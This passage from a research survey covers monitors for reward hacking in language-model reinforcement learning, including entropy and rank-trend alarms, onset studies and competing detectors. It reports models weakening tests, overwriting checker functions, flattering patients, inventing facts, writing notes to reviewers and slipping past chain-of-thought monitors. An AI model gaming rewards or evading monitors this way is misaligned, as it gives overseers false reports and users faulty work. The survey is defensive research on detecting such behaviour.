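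Roussel compared this model with the hacker using six statistics, including the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread over the logged games. Entropy separated the two models perfectly. To count as specific to hacking, a statistic also had to correlate more strongly with the estimated gap between proxy and true score than with the variance of the weights, by a margin of 0.15. Entropy's correlations were −0.42 with the gap and 0.37 with the variance, so it did not meet this criterion, and neither did the other five statistics. The comparison involved only one hacker and one benign model, and the hacker's estimated gap was unreliable because so few logged games resembled its play.

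### When the hack shares a label with honest work

Even a clear change in behaviour leaves choice entropy unchanged if the labels don't record it. Suppose a team trains a coding agent and labels each answer by whether it edits only the solution or also the tests. At first, nearly all the test edits add useful checks, but later nearly all of them weaken the checks so that faulty code passes.

| Step | Edits only the solution | Adds checks | Weakens checks | Entropy, two labels (bits) | Entropy, three labels (bits) |
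|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 70% | 1% | 29% | 0.88 | 0.94 |

With two labels, the share of answers that edit tests is 30 percent throughout, so entropy stays at 0.88 bits and a rank-trend test on "edits the tests" detects no trend. No threshold could help, because the readings are identical.

Splitting the second label in two would fix the rank-trend monitor, which could then detect weakened checks growing from 1 to 29 percent. It would help the entropy monitor much less. The three-label entropy first rises, as it did in the earlier examples of a rare hack taking over, and then returns to exactly its starting value. By step 100 the hack has replaced an honest habit that had been just as common, and entropy depends only on how common each label is.

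### Can an alarm help if it can't tell good changes from bad?

Wang and colleagues make a general version of this objection in their survey. They call the common practice of tracking the KL divergence between a model and its original version "fundamentally oblivious to the semantic direction of a policy shift". KL divergence combines every change in probability into one number, whatever the change means. They add that a model can exploit a rare feature, such as a flattering tone, with little effect on that number. As evidence, they cite studies in which models over-optimised their reward despite strict limits on KL divergence.

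A short calculation shows how small the effect can be. Suppose the original model flatters the user in a fraction *q* of its answers, and the new model always does so but is otherwise unchanged. The new model's KL divergence from the original is then ln(1/*q*) per answer. If *q* is 1 percent, this is 4.6 nats, or about 0.015 nats per token in a 300-token answer. Ordinary changes in wording could easily hide a difference that small.

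The survey raises this objection to KL divergence, and only part of it applies to choice entropy. A monitor that records one labelled decision per answer doesn't dilute that decision among hundreds of tokens, so a hack with its own label can't grow from 1 to 100 percent without a large change in the recorded shares. The part of the objection about direction applies even more strongly to entropy than to KL divergence. In the three-label example, entropy is the same at step 0 and step 100, while the KL divergence between them is 1.36 bits because it compares each option's share with its own earlier share.

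An entropy alarm can still be useful if it can't tell hacking from honest narrowing, as long as false alarms are uncommon, because someone can read some of the model's answers and decide whether the change is a hack. If Roussel had inspected every model that set off the Wordle alarm, that would have meant checking five models: the three hackers, the honest improver and one more, not in the table, whose true score had hardly changed. Finding three hacks would have justified the two unnecessary inspections.

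The degraded player doesn't undermine the reply much either. Its effective sample size was high enough to get a usable estimate of its proxy reward from the logs, which was 0.365, compared with 0.396 for the trusted model. A team could have rejected the player because of its lower estimated reward, without any alarm.

But if nearly every successful run sets off the alarm, the alarm doesn't help a team decide which runs to inspect. Reading a few answers from every run at fixed intervals would be just as informative, and would also cover runs in which entropy never falls.

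The reply doesn't help when a hack fails to set off the alarm, because nobody is prompted to look. An alarm for unusual entropy in either direction would reduce this problem. All of Metoyer's tampering runs had unusually high entropy compared with runs that had no reset action. Such an alarm might also detect the early rise in entropy when a rare hack begins to spread. It would need clean runs for comparison, and it still couldn't detect the weakened checks in the two-label example, where entropy never changes.

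Inspection can also miss the hack. Someone who checked only the solve rate of Roussel's best-solving hacking model would have thought it had improved. Reading individual games might not have helped much, because the model's true score was lower than the starting model's on 35 percent of the secret words, equal on 29 percent and higher on about 36 percent. Its true score fell overall because of larger losses on some words, which a small sample could easily miss.

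Even a full evaluation can wrongly suggest hacking. The fifth model that set off the Wordle alarm at first looked like a hacker because its true score was 0.051 lower than the starting model's. Roussel withdrew the claim after repeating the training and using the same secret words for both models, which gave differences of −0.002 and +0.002.

An alarm is easier to investigate when it comes with information about which choices have changed. The last column of the Wordle table gives some of this information by showing how often each model makes guesses that the trusted model almost never makes. The rate was 1 percent for the honest improver and 15 or 16 percent for the hackers, though all four set off the alarm. But it was also 12 percent for the withdrawn model, whose true score had hardly changed, so unfamiliar choices are a reason to look more closely, not proof of a hack. A choice-entropy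 monitor could similarly report the options whose shares have grown most. With three labels, that would direct a reader to the weakened checks.

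## How far do results carry across tasks, models and seeds?

A threshold fitted on a few runs can fail on a new run if the model never hacks, if it starts hacking much earlier or later than in those runs, or if the monitored signal looks different when it hacks.

A monitor's design and error estimates depend on whether hacking occurs in the pilot runs, when it starts and how it changes the signal. If every pilot run hacks, the team has no clean runs from which to estimate false alarms, and if none does, it can't tell how many hacks the alarm would miss. When hacking starts determines which early steps can serve as a baseline and how long the averaging window can be. How the signal changes determines where to set the threshold and whether the alarm should respond to falls or rises. Repeating a run with new seeds shows how often and when one recipe leads to hacking, but little about other tasks.

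### Some runs never hack

*hacktrace* (2026) reports the outcomes of twenty code-generation runs, ten at each of two values of a training coefficient, λ. With λ at 0, seven runs hacked, two collapsed and solved nothing, and one stayed honest. The hacking runs had pass rates of at least 90 percent on the visible tests and 1.7 percent on all the tests. The honest run would make a poor control because it passed only 8 percent of the visible tests.

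With λ at 10, two runs hacked, one collapsed and seven stayed honest. Seeds didn't keep the same outcomes across the two sets of runs. Seed 5 collapsed in the first set and hacked in the second, while seed 4 did the opposite. A team therefore can't rely on a seed that was safe under one recipe to be safe under another.

Whether a run hacks also depends on the difficulty of the problems. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with the `run_tests()` loophole, using ten seeds for each setting. All ten unmonitored runs hacked on the standard problems, which the model initially solved 20 percent of the time. Only six hacked on an easier set, which it initially solved 49 percent of the time. Doubling the length of the easy runs to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the four clean runs weren't just slow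 to start hacking.

If 60 percent of runs hack, there is about an 8 percent chance that all five runs in a pilot will hack. A team could then easily conclude that hacking is inevitable, and it would have no clean runs for setting a limit.

The same shortcut can appear in one task and not in another. Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a language-model judge. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit a bonus for a friendly tone in medical advice but not in instruction-following, and a bonus for a fixed format in instruction-following but not in medical advice. They suspect that in the two runs without exploitation, the rewarded behaviours were too rare for the model to find in time. Since they ran each setting once, chance could also explain the difference.

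Exploit rates also differ between models. Khalifa and colleagues gave three Qwen models the same training and tested them on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Between 5 and 40 percent of the solutions that passed the visible tests looked like exploits, and the larger and coding-specialised models were more prone to them.

### When hacking begins

The largest study of onset is *SimHack*, the source of the running example. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU-hours to collect 325 runs under 33 training recipes, with over 19.3 million sampled answers. A recipe covers the starting model, the problems and their order, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem. Onset is again the step at which hacks make up half of the sampled answers.

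They ran eight of the 4-billion-parameter recipes ten times each. To see how well a few runs predict others, they repeatedly split each recipe's runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' median onsets. The table gives the average difference and their simulator's error.

| Recipe | Difference between two groups of five runs | Simulator's error |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
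| Random order 1 | 17% | 13% |
| Random order 2 | 28% | 14% |
| Hack-prone problems first | 27% | 8% |
| Hack-prone problems last | 45% | 18% |
| Easy problems first | 9% | 10% |
| 32 answers per problem instead of 16 | 40% | 19% |
| 64 answers per problem instead of 16 | 22% | 8% |
| Average | 23.5% | 11.3% |

Deng and colleagues use the last training step as the onset of any run that never reaches 50 percent. The zeros in the first row therefore probably mean that most of these runs never reached 50 percent, not that onset was perfectly predictable.

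If hacking onsets are roughly normally distributed, an average difference of 23.5 percent between medians of five runs implies that single runs have a standard deviation of about 40 percent of the typical onset. With a typical onset at step 100, hacking would start before step 60 in about one run in six. In those runs, a baseline measured over the first 60 steps would include some hacking, and the monitor would treat hacking as normal behavior.

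These figures don't include variation from the order of the problems, because the recipe keeps that order fixed when the seed changes. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions*, a new seed also shuffles the problems. Order alone has a large effect. Deng and colleagues found four orderings that delayed the onset of hacking, measured in training steps, by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four baseline orderings.

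In an earlier version of the Qwen3-4B coding environment, the model hacked in every unmonitored run after about 80 to 100 steps. This result came from only three seeds, which is too few to show that the timing is reliable.

### Why the initial hacking rate is a poor guide

A higher initial rate of hacking does not always mean an earlier onset. In Deng and colleagues' runs, one model with a higher initial rate took longer to reach onset than another with a lower rate. They cite Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), which treats hacking as a matter of training dynamics as well as badly specified rewards, for the view that the initial rate is informative.

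The simple model of training from earlier shows how this can happen. A hack that started at 1 percent took 46 steps to reach half of all answers. Starting at 0.1 percent, it would take 69. If it started at 1 percent but the logarithm of its odds grew half as fast, it would take 92. Cutting the starting rate tenfold therefore delays the hack less than halving its speed of growth, and that speed depends on the training recipe.

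A hack usually turns up sooner in training when the model generates more answers per problem. If one answer in a thousand contains the hack, it appears in under a quarter of batches with 16 answers to each of 16 problems, but in 64 percent of batches with 64 answers to each. As expected, Deng and colleagues saw earlier onsets with more answers per problem.

Wang and colleagues offer another explanation for differences in timing. Over the first 60 steps, before any hacking, they compared the odds that a good answer contained the shortcut with the odds that a poor answer did. A ratio above 1 means the shortcut is more common in good answers than in poor ones, so ordinary learning reinforces it too.

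The six hacking runs mostly fit this pattern. The three with ratios between 0.91 and 1.09 reached onset by step 116, while the two with ratios of 0.53 and 0.57 took more than 450 steps. The rank correlation between ratio and onset is −0.83, but it is based on only six runs.

The timing also depended more on the shortcut than on the task. The onset of favoured words differed by only 25 steps between the two tasks, and that of self-praise by 18. In both tasks, self-praise set in more than 300 steps after favoured words. This is mildly encouraging for transfer between tasks, but it covers only two shortcuts and one model.

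### Predicting onset before training

SimHack, the simulator, keeps three probabilities for every training problem: that an answer is correct, that it is a hack, and that it is neither. At each simulated step it

1. draws a batch of answers from these probabilities,
2. compares their rewards within each group, as GRPO does,
3. adjusts the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the batch.

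The last step matters because reinforcing a hack on one problem can make it more likely on others.

Deng and colleagues fitted the size of these adjustments to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They estimated the larger model's starting probabilities from answers it gave before training and simulated 100 runs for each of the eight recipes in the table. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 percent on average. Across recipes, the rank correlation between predicted and actual onset was 0.85.

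The researchers point out that five real runs of the target recipe did worse, with an error of 23.5 percent and a rank correlation of 0.67. Part of that gap arises because a median of five real runs is much noisier than a median of 100 simulated ones. With only eight recipes, the 95 percent interval for a correlation of 0.85 is also wide, from roughly 0.4 to 0.97. The result is still useful, because the ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while a single run of the larger model takes about 49.

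A team could use the predicted onset to decide when to check most often. If the simulated onsets have a median of step 100 and one in five comes before step 70, the team could read a few answers every 20 steps at first, finish measuring its baseline before about step 40, and check every second step from then on. Checking less often when hacking is unlikely would also reduce the chance of a false alarm. Because the simulator produces the whole hacking curve, the team could schedule its checks around the step at which hacks pass 5 percent instead of 50.

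However, this use depends on the early onsets, where the simulator is less impressive. Deng and colleagues scored its prediction of the 20th percentile with a measure that penalises a late prediction four times as heavily as one that is early by the same amount. Its average loss was 0.079, compared with 0.083 for five real runs, but for the recipe with 32 answers per problem, its loss was almost four times that of the real runs. A team should therefore start checking well before the predicted date.

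The forecast also requires reference runs in the same environment and a way to label the hack. It can therefore help with a known loophole that the team can't easily close, but it can't predict when a model will start exploiting an undiscovered one.

### The same word for different behaviour

Even with the same model and loophole, two studies can date the start of hacking differently because they define it differently. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* counts a model as hacking at a given step if more of its answers exploit the loophole than solve the problem. The model was solving about 35 percent of problems when hacking took off, so it could meet this definition once about 35 percent of its answers were hacks, well before it met Deng and colleagues' definition.

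The definition also includes degenerated runs, in which the model solves less than half as many problems as it did before training. This happened in 12 of 670 runs, and all 12 had either a monitor or partial credit for passing some of the tests. Entropy collapsed in these runs, so counting them as hacks would make an entropy alarm look better at detecting reward hacking than it is.

The paper's other two environments show how much the form of a hack can change. In medical chat, the prompt includes a leading question from the patient. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer, but it can hack the reward by agreeing with the patient's wrong diagnosis, which earns half a point.

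In this task the model already hacks sometimes before training, so there is no first appearance to detect. Only half of the leading questions suggest a wrong diagnosis, so even a model that agreed with every patient would hack in about half of its answers. The hack rate might therefore never reach the 50 percent onset threshold that works for the coding task.

In the biography task, the model writes a paragraph about a famous person. A language model extracts up to 20 factual claims, and another checks them against part of the person's Wikipedia page. Detail is the number of claims divided by 15, capped at 1, and correctness is the share of claims that the page supports. The reward also includes a score for quality and a small penalty for overly simple sentences. The loophole only changes the weights, doubling the reward for detail.

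| Average score | Before training | Trained with equal weights | Trained with detail doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

With the doubled weight, the model put about 14 claims in each biography, and the page supported only about one in nine of them. The model invented dates, places and award years. Because hacking took hold much earlier than in the coding task, the researchers trained for 200 steps instead of 400.

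No discrete choice separates honest biographies from hacked ones. The researchers count a biography as a hack if its detail score is above 0.70 and its correctness score is below 0.20. They chose these cut-offs from the scores of their baseline runs. A choice-entropy monitor would have to bin the number of claims, as Smaldino did with rewards.

A rank-trend monitor could track the number of claims, but that number also rises in honest training, from about 4.5 to 5.6. If it rose steadily in both the honest run and the hacking run, the test would give both the same tau, because it ignores the size of the increase. A limit of ten claims would separate the two runs.

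Even a measure of the true objective might not help here. The researchers measure performance as the total score with equal weights, which was 1.46 for the hacking runs. The honest runs could have scored at most 1.40, the sum of their three averages. The behaviour is a hack because the model gained detail by giving up accuracy, and the total does not show this trade-off.

A model can also change how it hacks the reward when it moves to a new task. Khalifa and colleagues' models learned to override the checking function in Countdown-Code, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected outputs of the visible tests into their solutions. A label such as "edits the checker" would not have covered the second method.

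Early samples can mislead a team choosing which behaviour to track, because the most common suspicious behaviour at the start may not be the one that grows. Deng and colleagues studied a second loophole, where code earns full reward if it passes the examples shown in the prompt. At first, most of the answers that passed only these examples were honest but faulty programs. Answers that stored the expected outputs were much rarer, but they eventually became dominant.

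Some hacks also spread more slowly because they are hard for the model to carry out. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to produce each of their planted features, it succeeded 95 to 100 percent of the time for three of them but only 66 percent for the fixed format. Use of the shortcut rose by at least 40 percent within 100 steps of onset in five of their six hacking runs, all but the fixed-format one. A short window that worked for the other runs might have missed this slower rise.

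### When high entropy means opposite things

The meaning of an entropy reading can reverse between settings. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that can use extra computation on a decision, for instance by trying several actions before choosing one. Many systems do this when token entropy is high, on the assumption that an uncertain model benefits most. The study covers run-time decisions by models that have finished training, so its results don't directly test a training monitor.

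For each decision, the researchers estimated how much the extra computation improved the final result, then calculated the Spearman correlation between that improvement and token entropy. If extra computation helped more when token entropy was higher, as is usually assumed, every correlation would be positive.

| Task | Qwen3 | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several sources) | −0.33 | +0.18 | −0.35 |
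| FEVER (checking claims) | −0.12 | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| APPS (programming) | +0.32 | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | +0.13 | +0.34 | +0.29 |

All of these except Phi-3.5's result on APPS were statistically significant. The sign of the correlation was consistent across models on WebShop but changed between models on the other three tasks. Correlations were mostly weak on two further tasks.

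Li and colleagues trained a rule that combined entropy with other features, such as the number of steps taken. When they reversed all of its weights, so that the rule used the wrong direction, the agents' success rates fell by 23 to 37 percentage points on three of the six tasks.

Their explanation is that entropy can be high either because a model has several good options, in which case trying them out helps, or because it lacks the information it needs, in which case trying more options only adds mistakes. The overall correlation depends on how common each case is, which varies with the task and what the model already knows.

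One of the paper's experiments only partly supports this explanation. Giving the HotpotQA agent the correct evidence raised the correlation from −0.04 to +0.31, as predicted. But restricting the agent's access to evidence also raised the correlation, to +0.12, although the explanation implies it should fall. The evidence for the sign reversals is therefore stronger than the evidence for this explanation of them.

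Training monitors have a similar problem, though nobody has measured it as systematically. Entropy fell before the collapses in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, while Metoyer's tampering agents ended with higher entropy than the honest ones. An alarm for falling entropy that worked on one task may therefore not work on another.

### What a transfer test needs

A transfer test fits the alarm on some tasks and scores it on others. With the three environments above, a team could choose the threshold, window and direction on coding and medical chat, freeze them, and score the alarm on biographies. It would then repeat the test, holding out each of the other two tasks in turn. The same design works across models, such as fitting on Qwen and scoring on Llama.

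A team applying a monitor to a new task has to specify whether it is reusing the alarm threshold itself, such as 0.5 bits, or only the procedure for setting it, such as placing it just below the lowest entropy in ten clean runs of the new task. The procedure is more likely to work because it adjusts to each task's normal entropy, but it requires new clean runs for each task.

Each combination of task and model also needs several seeds, with the loophole open in some runs and closed in others, because outcomes can differ across seeds, as they did for the 8-billion-parameter model in the Dark Room study. Ten seeds with the loophole open and ten with it closed in each of the three environments would make 60 runs of Qwen3-4B. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* reports 8 to 12 GPU-hours per run, so the 60 runs would take 480 to 720 GPU-hours. If only 60 percent of the open runs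 hacked, each task would provide about six hacking runs, too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. The study should also report whether a new seed reshuffles the training problems.

Running more seeds can't make up for testing too few tasks. Suppose an alarm catches all ten hacks in coding, all ten in medical chat and none of the ten in biographies. A reader who saw only the pooled detection rate of 67 percent would think the alarm works most of the time on each task, when it fails completely on one.

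To show how far its results carry across tasks, models and seeds, the study should list each run's task, model and seed, whether reward hacking occurred, the range of possible onsets, and the step of any alarm. It should list degenerate runs separately from hacks.

A run that never hacks should be recorded as having no onset. Deng and colleagues use the last step as the onset for such runs, which is workable for comparing recipes but would distort a test of alarms. A false alarm at step 150 of a clean 400-step run, for example, would count as a warning 250 steps ahead.

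A first test may not need any new training. Deng and colleagues plan to release their logs, which include the text, label and reward of the sampled answers at every step. Anyone could then compute choice entropy and rank trends, fit an alarm on the runs with the `run_tests()` loophole, and score it on the 20 runs with the visible-examples loophole. They could also fit an alarm on the 0.6-billion-parameter model's runs and score it on the larger model's.

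## How do these monitors compare with other detectors, and what should follow an alarm?

Entropy and rank-trend monitors track how a model's answers change over a run but can't show whether any particular answer is a hack. Most other detectors examine one answer at a time. They use different information, usually require more resources, and miss different hacks.

| Detector | What it needs | Extra work | What it can miss |
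|---|---|---|---|
| Direct output check | A rule for a known hack, or hidden tests | Little | Hacks that the rule or tests don't cover |
| Model judge reading the reasoning | A second model and readable reasoning | One model call per answer | Hacks that the reasoning doesn't reveal |
| TRACE | Written reasoning and the training reward | Dozens of short completions per answer | Hacks on tasks that need little reasoning |
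| Evaluator Stress Test | A scorer that can rate altered answers | About ten altered versions per answer | Hacks that survive the alterations |
| Activation probe | Access to the model's internals and labelled examples | Little, once trained | Hacks unlike the examples |
| Choice entropy | A fixed list of options | Counting | Hacks that share a label with honest work or don't lower entropy |
| Rank trend | One named behaviour | Counting | Hacks that nobody named or that have stopped growing |

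No published study appears to compare an entropy or rank-trend monitor with any other detector on the same training runs, so nobody can yet rank them by accuracy. *RH-Detect* (2026), which combines material from eleven public datasets on reward hacking, compares only language models as detectors.

### Checking the answers directly

The simplest detector is a rule that flags a known hack, such as code that defines its own `run_tests()`. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) extends this approach by planting loopholes whose use a program can check deterministically, but the check covers only those loopholes.

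Hidden tests can flag hacks that nobody anticipated. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones is suspicious, although it may just have a bug. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared three detection methods, including hidden tests and model judges, and its researchers reviewed every problem that the automated methods flagged. They found that models sometimes attempt a hack and still fail the visible tests. A monitor that inspects only high-scoring answers would miss these failed attempts, which could be an early sign of a hack the model hasn't yet learned to carry out.

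### Reading the model's reasoning

A second language model can monitor the model being trained by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI tested this on a frontier reasoning model in training, which had to make all the unit tests pass in a partly finished code repository. One monitor was given only the model's actions, such as its edits and commands. Another was also given its reasoning and caught far more hacks, because the model often stated its plan in phrases such as "Let's hack". Baker, Huizinga and colleagues report in the accompanying paper that a weaker model can monitor a stronger one, as GPT-4o did with o3-mini.

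Chain-of-thought monitoring can fail when the reasoning looks innocent. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested saved checkpoints of a seven-billion-parameter model that another team had trained to hack rewards. The monitor had to detect when the model switched to a different programming library in a setting that subtly nudged its choices. It caught 75 percent of the switches before that training and 25 percent after 1,200 steps. The paper calls this result illustrative because the samples were small and switching libraries isn't the hack the model had learned.

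### How early can the model earn its reward?

TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) is meant to detect hacks that are hidden in a model's reasoning. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) assume that exploiting a loophole usually takes less effort than solving the task. They cut the model's reasoning short at several points, force the model to answer each time, and measure the average proxy reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used.

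Suppose the cuts come at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of the reasoning. A hacking model might earn 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1, while an honest one earns 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The averages give approximate scores of 0.92 and 0.28. An answer counts as a hack if its score is above the model's average before training.

The researchers planted loopholes in maths and programming tasks and trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with and without them. In one maths task, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as the problem number. A three-billion-parameter model trained with this loophole got 75.2 percent of problems right when the problem number matched the answer, 19.6 percent when there was no number and 1.3 percent when the number was wrong. A model trained without the loophole scored about 27 percent in all three cases.

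They then compared TRACE with a much larger judge that read the reasoning. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged answers that are hacks) and recall (the share of hacks flagged). The ranges show how scores varied across trained models.

| Task and loophole | Judge | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, answer disguised in the prompt | 0.52–0.76 | 0.88–0.96 |
| Maths, checker accepts any negative number | 0.39–0.83 | 0.88–0.96 |
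| Code, solution given in the prompt | 0.05–0.16 | 0.59–0.65 |
| Code, checker accepts any program containing "else" | 0.46 | 0.59 |

TRACE outperformed the other detectors in every comparison, but its results were much weaker on code than on maths. All the loopholes were artificial and easy to exploit, which suits a method that detects low effort.

In an example from the maths runs, the TRACE score rose sharply when hacking began and stayed flat in the honest run. Reasoning length and KL divergence from the original model moved similarly in both runs. The researchers didn't test entropy, but like entropy, KL divergence summarises the whole policy, and here it responded to honest learning as much as to hacking.

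TRACE works by cutting a model's reasoning short, so it can't score a model that answers immediately, as one of the hacking code models learned to do. The researchers also expect it to work poorly on multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess the answer before it reasons. Like an entropy baseline, its threshold assumes that the model wasn't already hacking before training. Sampling five completions at each of ten cuts also adds 12,800 completions for a batch of 256 answers, though most are short.

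*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) looks for the same kind of concealed hack using the model's gradients, which show how its parameters would change in response to an answer.

### Does the score survive harmless changes?

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, check whether a score depends on things that shouldn't matter. For a written answer, they make five versions with a different format but the same content, and five with different content but the same format. If Δ_format and Δ_content are the average falls in score, the test statistic is

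G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content)

plus a tiny constant in the denominator. The test flags an answer when G is above 0.6. In their example of a good summary, the falls were 0.08 and 0.15, so G is 0.35. In their example of a repetitive answer padded with bullet points and headers, changing the format lowered the score by 0.31 and changing the content raised it by 0.12, so G is 1.63. That answer is correctly flagged, although the paper states that G always lies between 0 and 1.

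The same idea would work on the LeetCode hack. A team could rerun each answer with a checker whose test function has a different name. An answer that only overwrites `run_tests()` would lose its score, while a real solution would keep it.

The researchers tested the method on 1,200 human-labelled pairs of responses from four tasks. They combined the stress test with two other detectors, one of which tracks whether the judge's scores still agree with human ratings. They report 74.2 percent precision and 78.6 percent recall overall, but these are the figures for the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. The averages across all eight are about 72 and 76 percent. Removing the stress test lowered the combined F1 only from 0.734 to 0.694, so much of the performance came from the other two detectors.

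The stress test alone caught only 12 to 18 percent of hacks that don't depend on format, such as invented citations or agreeing with a mistaken user. The tracker caught 67 to 71 percent of these, but it needs human ratings, the kind of trusted measure an inexpensive monitor is supposed to work without.

Akter and colleagues also report that the tracker's warnings came a median of three checkpoints, out of ten, before human raters noticed a decline in quality. Two of these warnings came at checkpoints 3 and 4, yet the published protocol reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms then. The lead time needs an independent test. If it holds up, the method would give early warning while adding little to training time, since the reported overhead for language models was 2.1 percent.

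They compared their system with several others, including one based on KL divergence (F1 of 0.652) and one based on activation probes (0.651), but not with an entropy or rank-trend monitor.

### Looking inside the model

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a network computes while it processes text. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three models with seven to eight billion parameters on mixtures of ordinary instructions and examples of reward hacking. They trained the probe only on models fine-tuned with no hacking examples or only hacking examples, then tested it on models fine-tuned on the mixtures as well.

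The classifier's F1 was between 0.76 and 0.96 on models that had seen some hacking examples, measured against GPT-4o's judgements of their answers. These models learned from worked examples, not through reinforcement learning. The classifier also learned to tell two fine-tuned models apart, so it may partly have recognised the style of the training data instead of hacking.

Results from reinforcement learning are less encouraging. In the biography task of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a probe caught 68 percent of hacks in its training data but only about 30 percent of those that emerged during the run. However, the probe also influenced the reward in that run.

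A small, informal experiment found that a probe added nothing to simple output checks. The experimenter used GRPO to train a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic, with a checker that also accepted one particular wrong number. The model began to exploit this loophole only after the experimenter printed the wrong number in the prompt, showed an example of copying it, and made the problems harder. True accuracy then fell from 64 percent to zero in about five steps.

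A probe that read the model's activations while it answered had an AUC of 0.998. But a program that compared the answer with the number in the prompt made no errors, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98. Before the model began to answer, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe's AUC was 0.565, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The experimenter then required the model to show its working, hoping for a hack that was harder to see, but the model learned to solve the problems honestly. This was one tiny model with one seed, so probes could still be useful for hidden hacks. Still, the experiment shows that a study of probes, or of any other complicated detector, should include the simplest output check as a comparison.

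### Where counting fits

Entropy and rank-trend monitors take little enough compute to run at every step. A 400-step run with 256 answers per step produces 102,400 answers. To check them all, a judge would need one model call per answer, and TRACE would need about five million short completions. If a few lines of code can label the answers, counting them takes almost no compute.

It makes sense to run the count-based monitors on every answer and save the detectors that need more compute for a few batches after an alarm, plus checks at fixed intervals in case the alarm misses something. Relying on small samples alone is risky because they can easily miss a rare hack. The judges that missed three of the six planted biases in Wang and colleagues' rubric experiments read only three answers at each of 16 steps. A hack present in 5 percent of answers would appear in a sample of three only about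 one time in seven.

Teams can also run trend tests on the output of other detectors. If a judge wrongly flags 5 percent of honest answers, a clean batch of 256 answers will contain about 13 flags, so a single flag is weak evidence of reward hacking. The team can test whether the share of flagged answers rises over training, because a constant rate of false flags adds to that share without creating a trend.

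The trend test fails if the detector gets worse as the model changes. Suppose hacks grow from 10 to 30 percent of answers while the judge's detection rate falls from 75 to 25 percent, the same fall as in the library-switching test. If we ignore false flags, the judge flags 7.5 percent of answers both times, so the trend test detects no increase.

### What to do after an alarm

After an alarm, someone should first read a sample of the model's answers. For an entropy alarm, the sample should come from the option whose share has grown most, and for a rank-trend alarm, from answers that show the behaviour named in the alarm. Thirty answers are a reasonable start, because if a tenth of the answers were hacks, a random sample of thirty would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one. Reading an earlier checkpoint's answers to the same prompts also helps, since a habit that looks odd may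 not be new.

Reviewers can also be too quick to dismiss an alarm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correctly flagged training environments as false positives, which left the flawed environments in use longer. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

Next, the team should give the current model and an earlier checkpoint the same prompts, then score their answers with a measure it trusts, such as hidden tests or expert ratings. If the proxy reward has risen while the trusted score has fallen, the model is probably hacking. Small samples can mislead here too, because the team needs about 330 independent answers from each checkpoint to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 35 to 25 percent correct.

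Training may need to stop while staff investigate an alarm. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has introduced monitoring that is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying model activity, and to pause automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. An automatic pause makes sense for serious alerts with few false alarms, but an entropy alarm that goes off in most successful runs would stop a lot of good training.

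If the hack is real, the team should return to a checkpoint from before it spread, which may be much earlier than the alarm. In the earlier example with eight honest methods, the hack grew from 1 percent of answers, and the entropy alarm went off at step 42, when it had reached 41 percent. Going back ten steps would still leave it at about 20 percent. To get below 2 percent, the team would have to go back to step 7. A log of each option's share makes it easier to choose the checkpoint.

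Returning to step 7 without repairing the reward would only delay the problem. The hack would still be rewarded, and in the simple model it would be back at 41 percent after another 35 steps.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. Staff had noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company resumed training from a checkpoint from before these habits appeared and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn them again.

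Both habits would have been easy to count once someone had thought of them, so a rank-trend monitor could have tracked them. Anthropic doesn't report using one, or using entropy in any way.

The notes to the reviewer also show why fixing the environments may not be enough without rolling back the model. The model learned to write these notes in environments whose prompts included a reviewer, then carried the habit to others. Fixing the original environments would stop rewarding the habit there, but it might persist elsewhere because nothing penalised it.

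Other habits could be more dangerous. When Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 environments that were open to reward hacking, the model became willing to attack simulated computer systems to complete its task. It had misbehaved less before this training.

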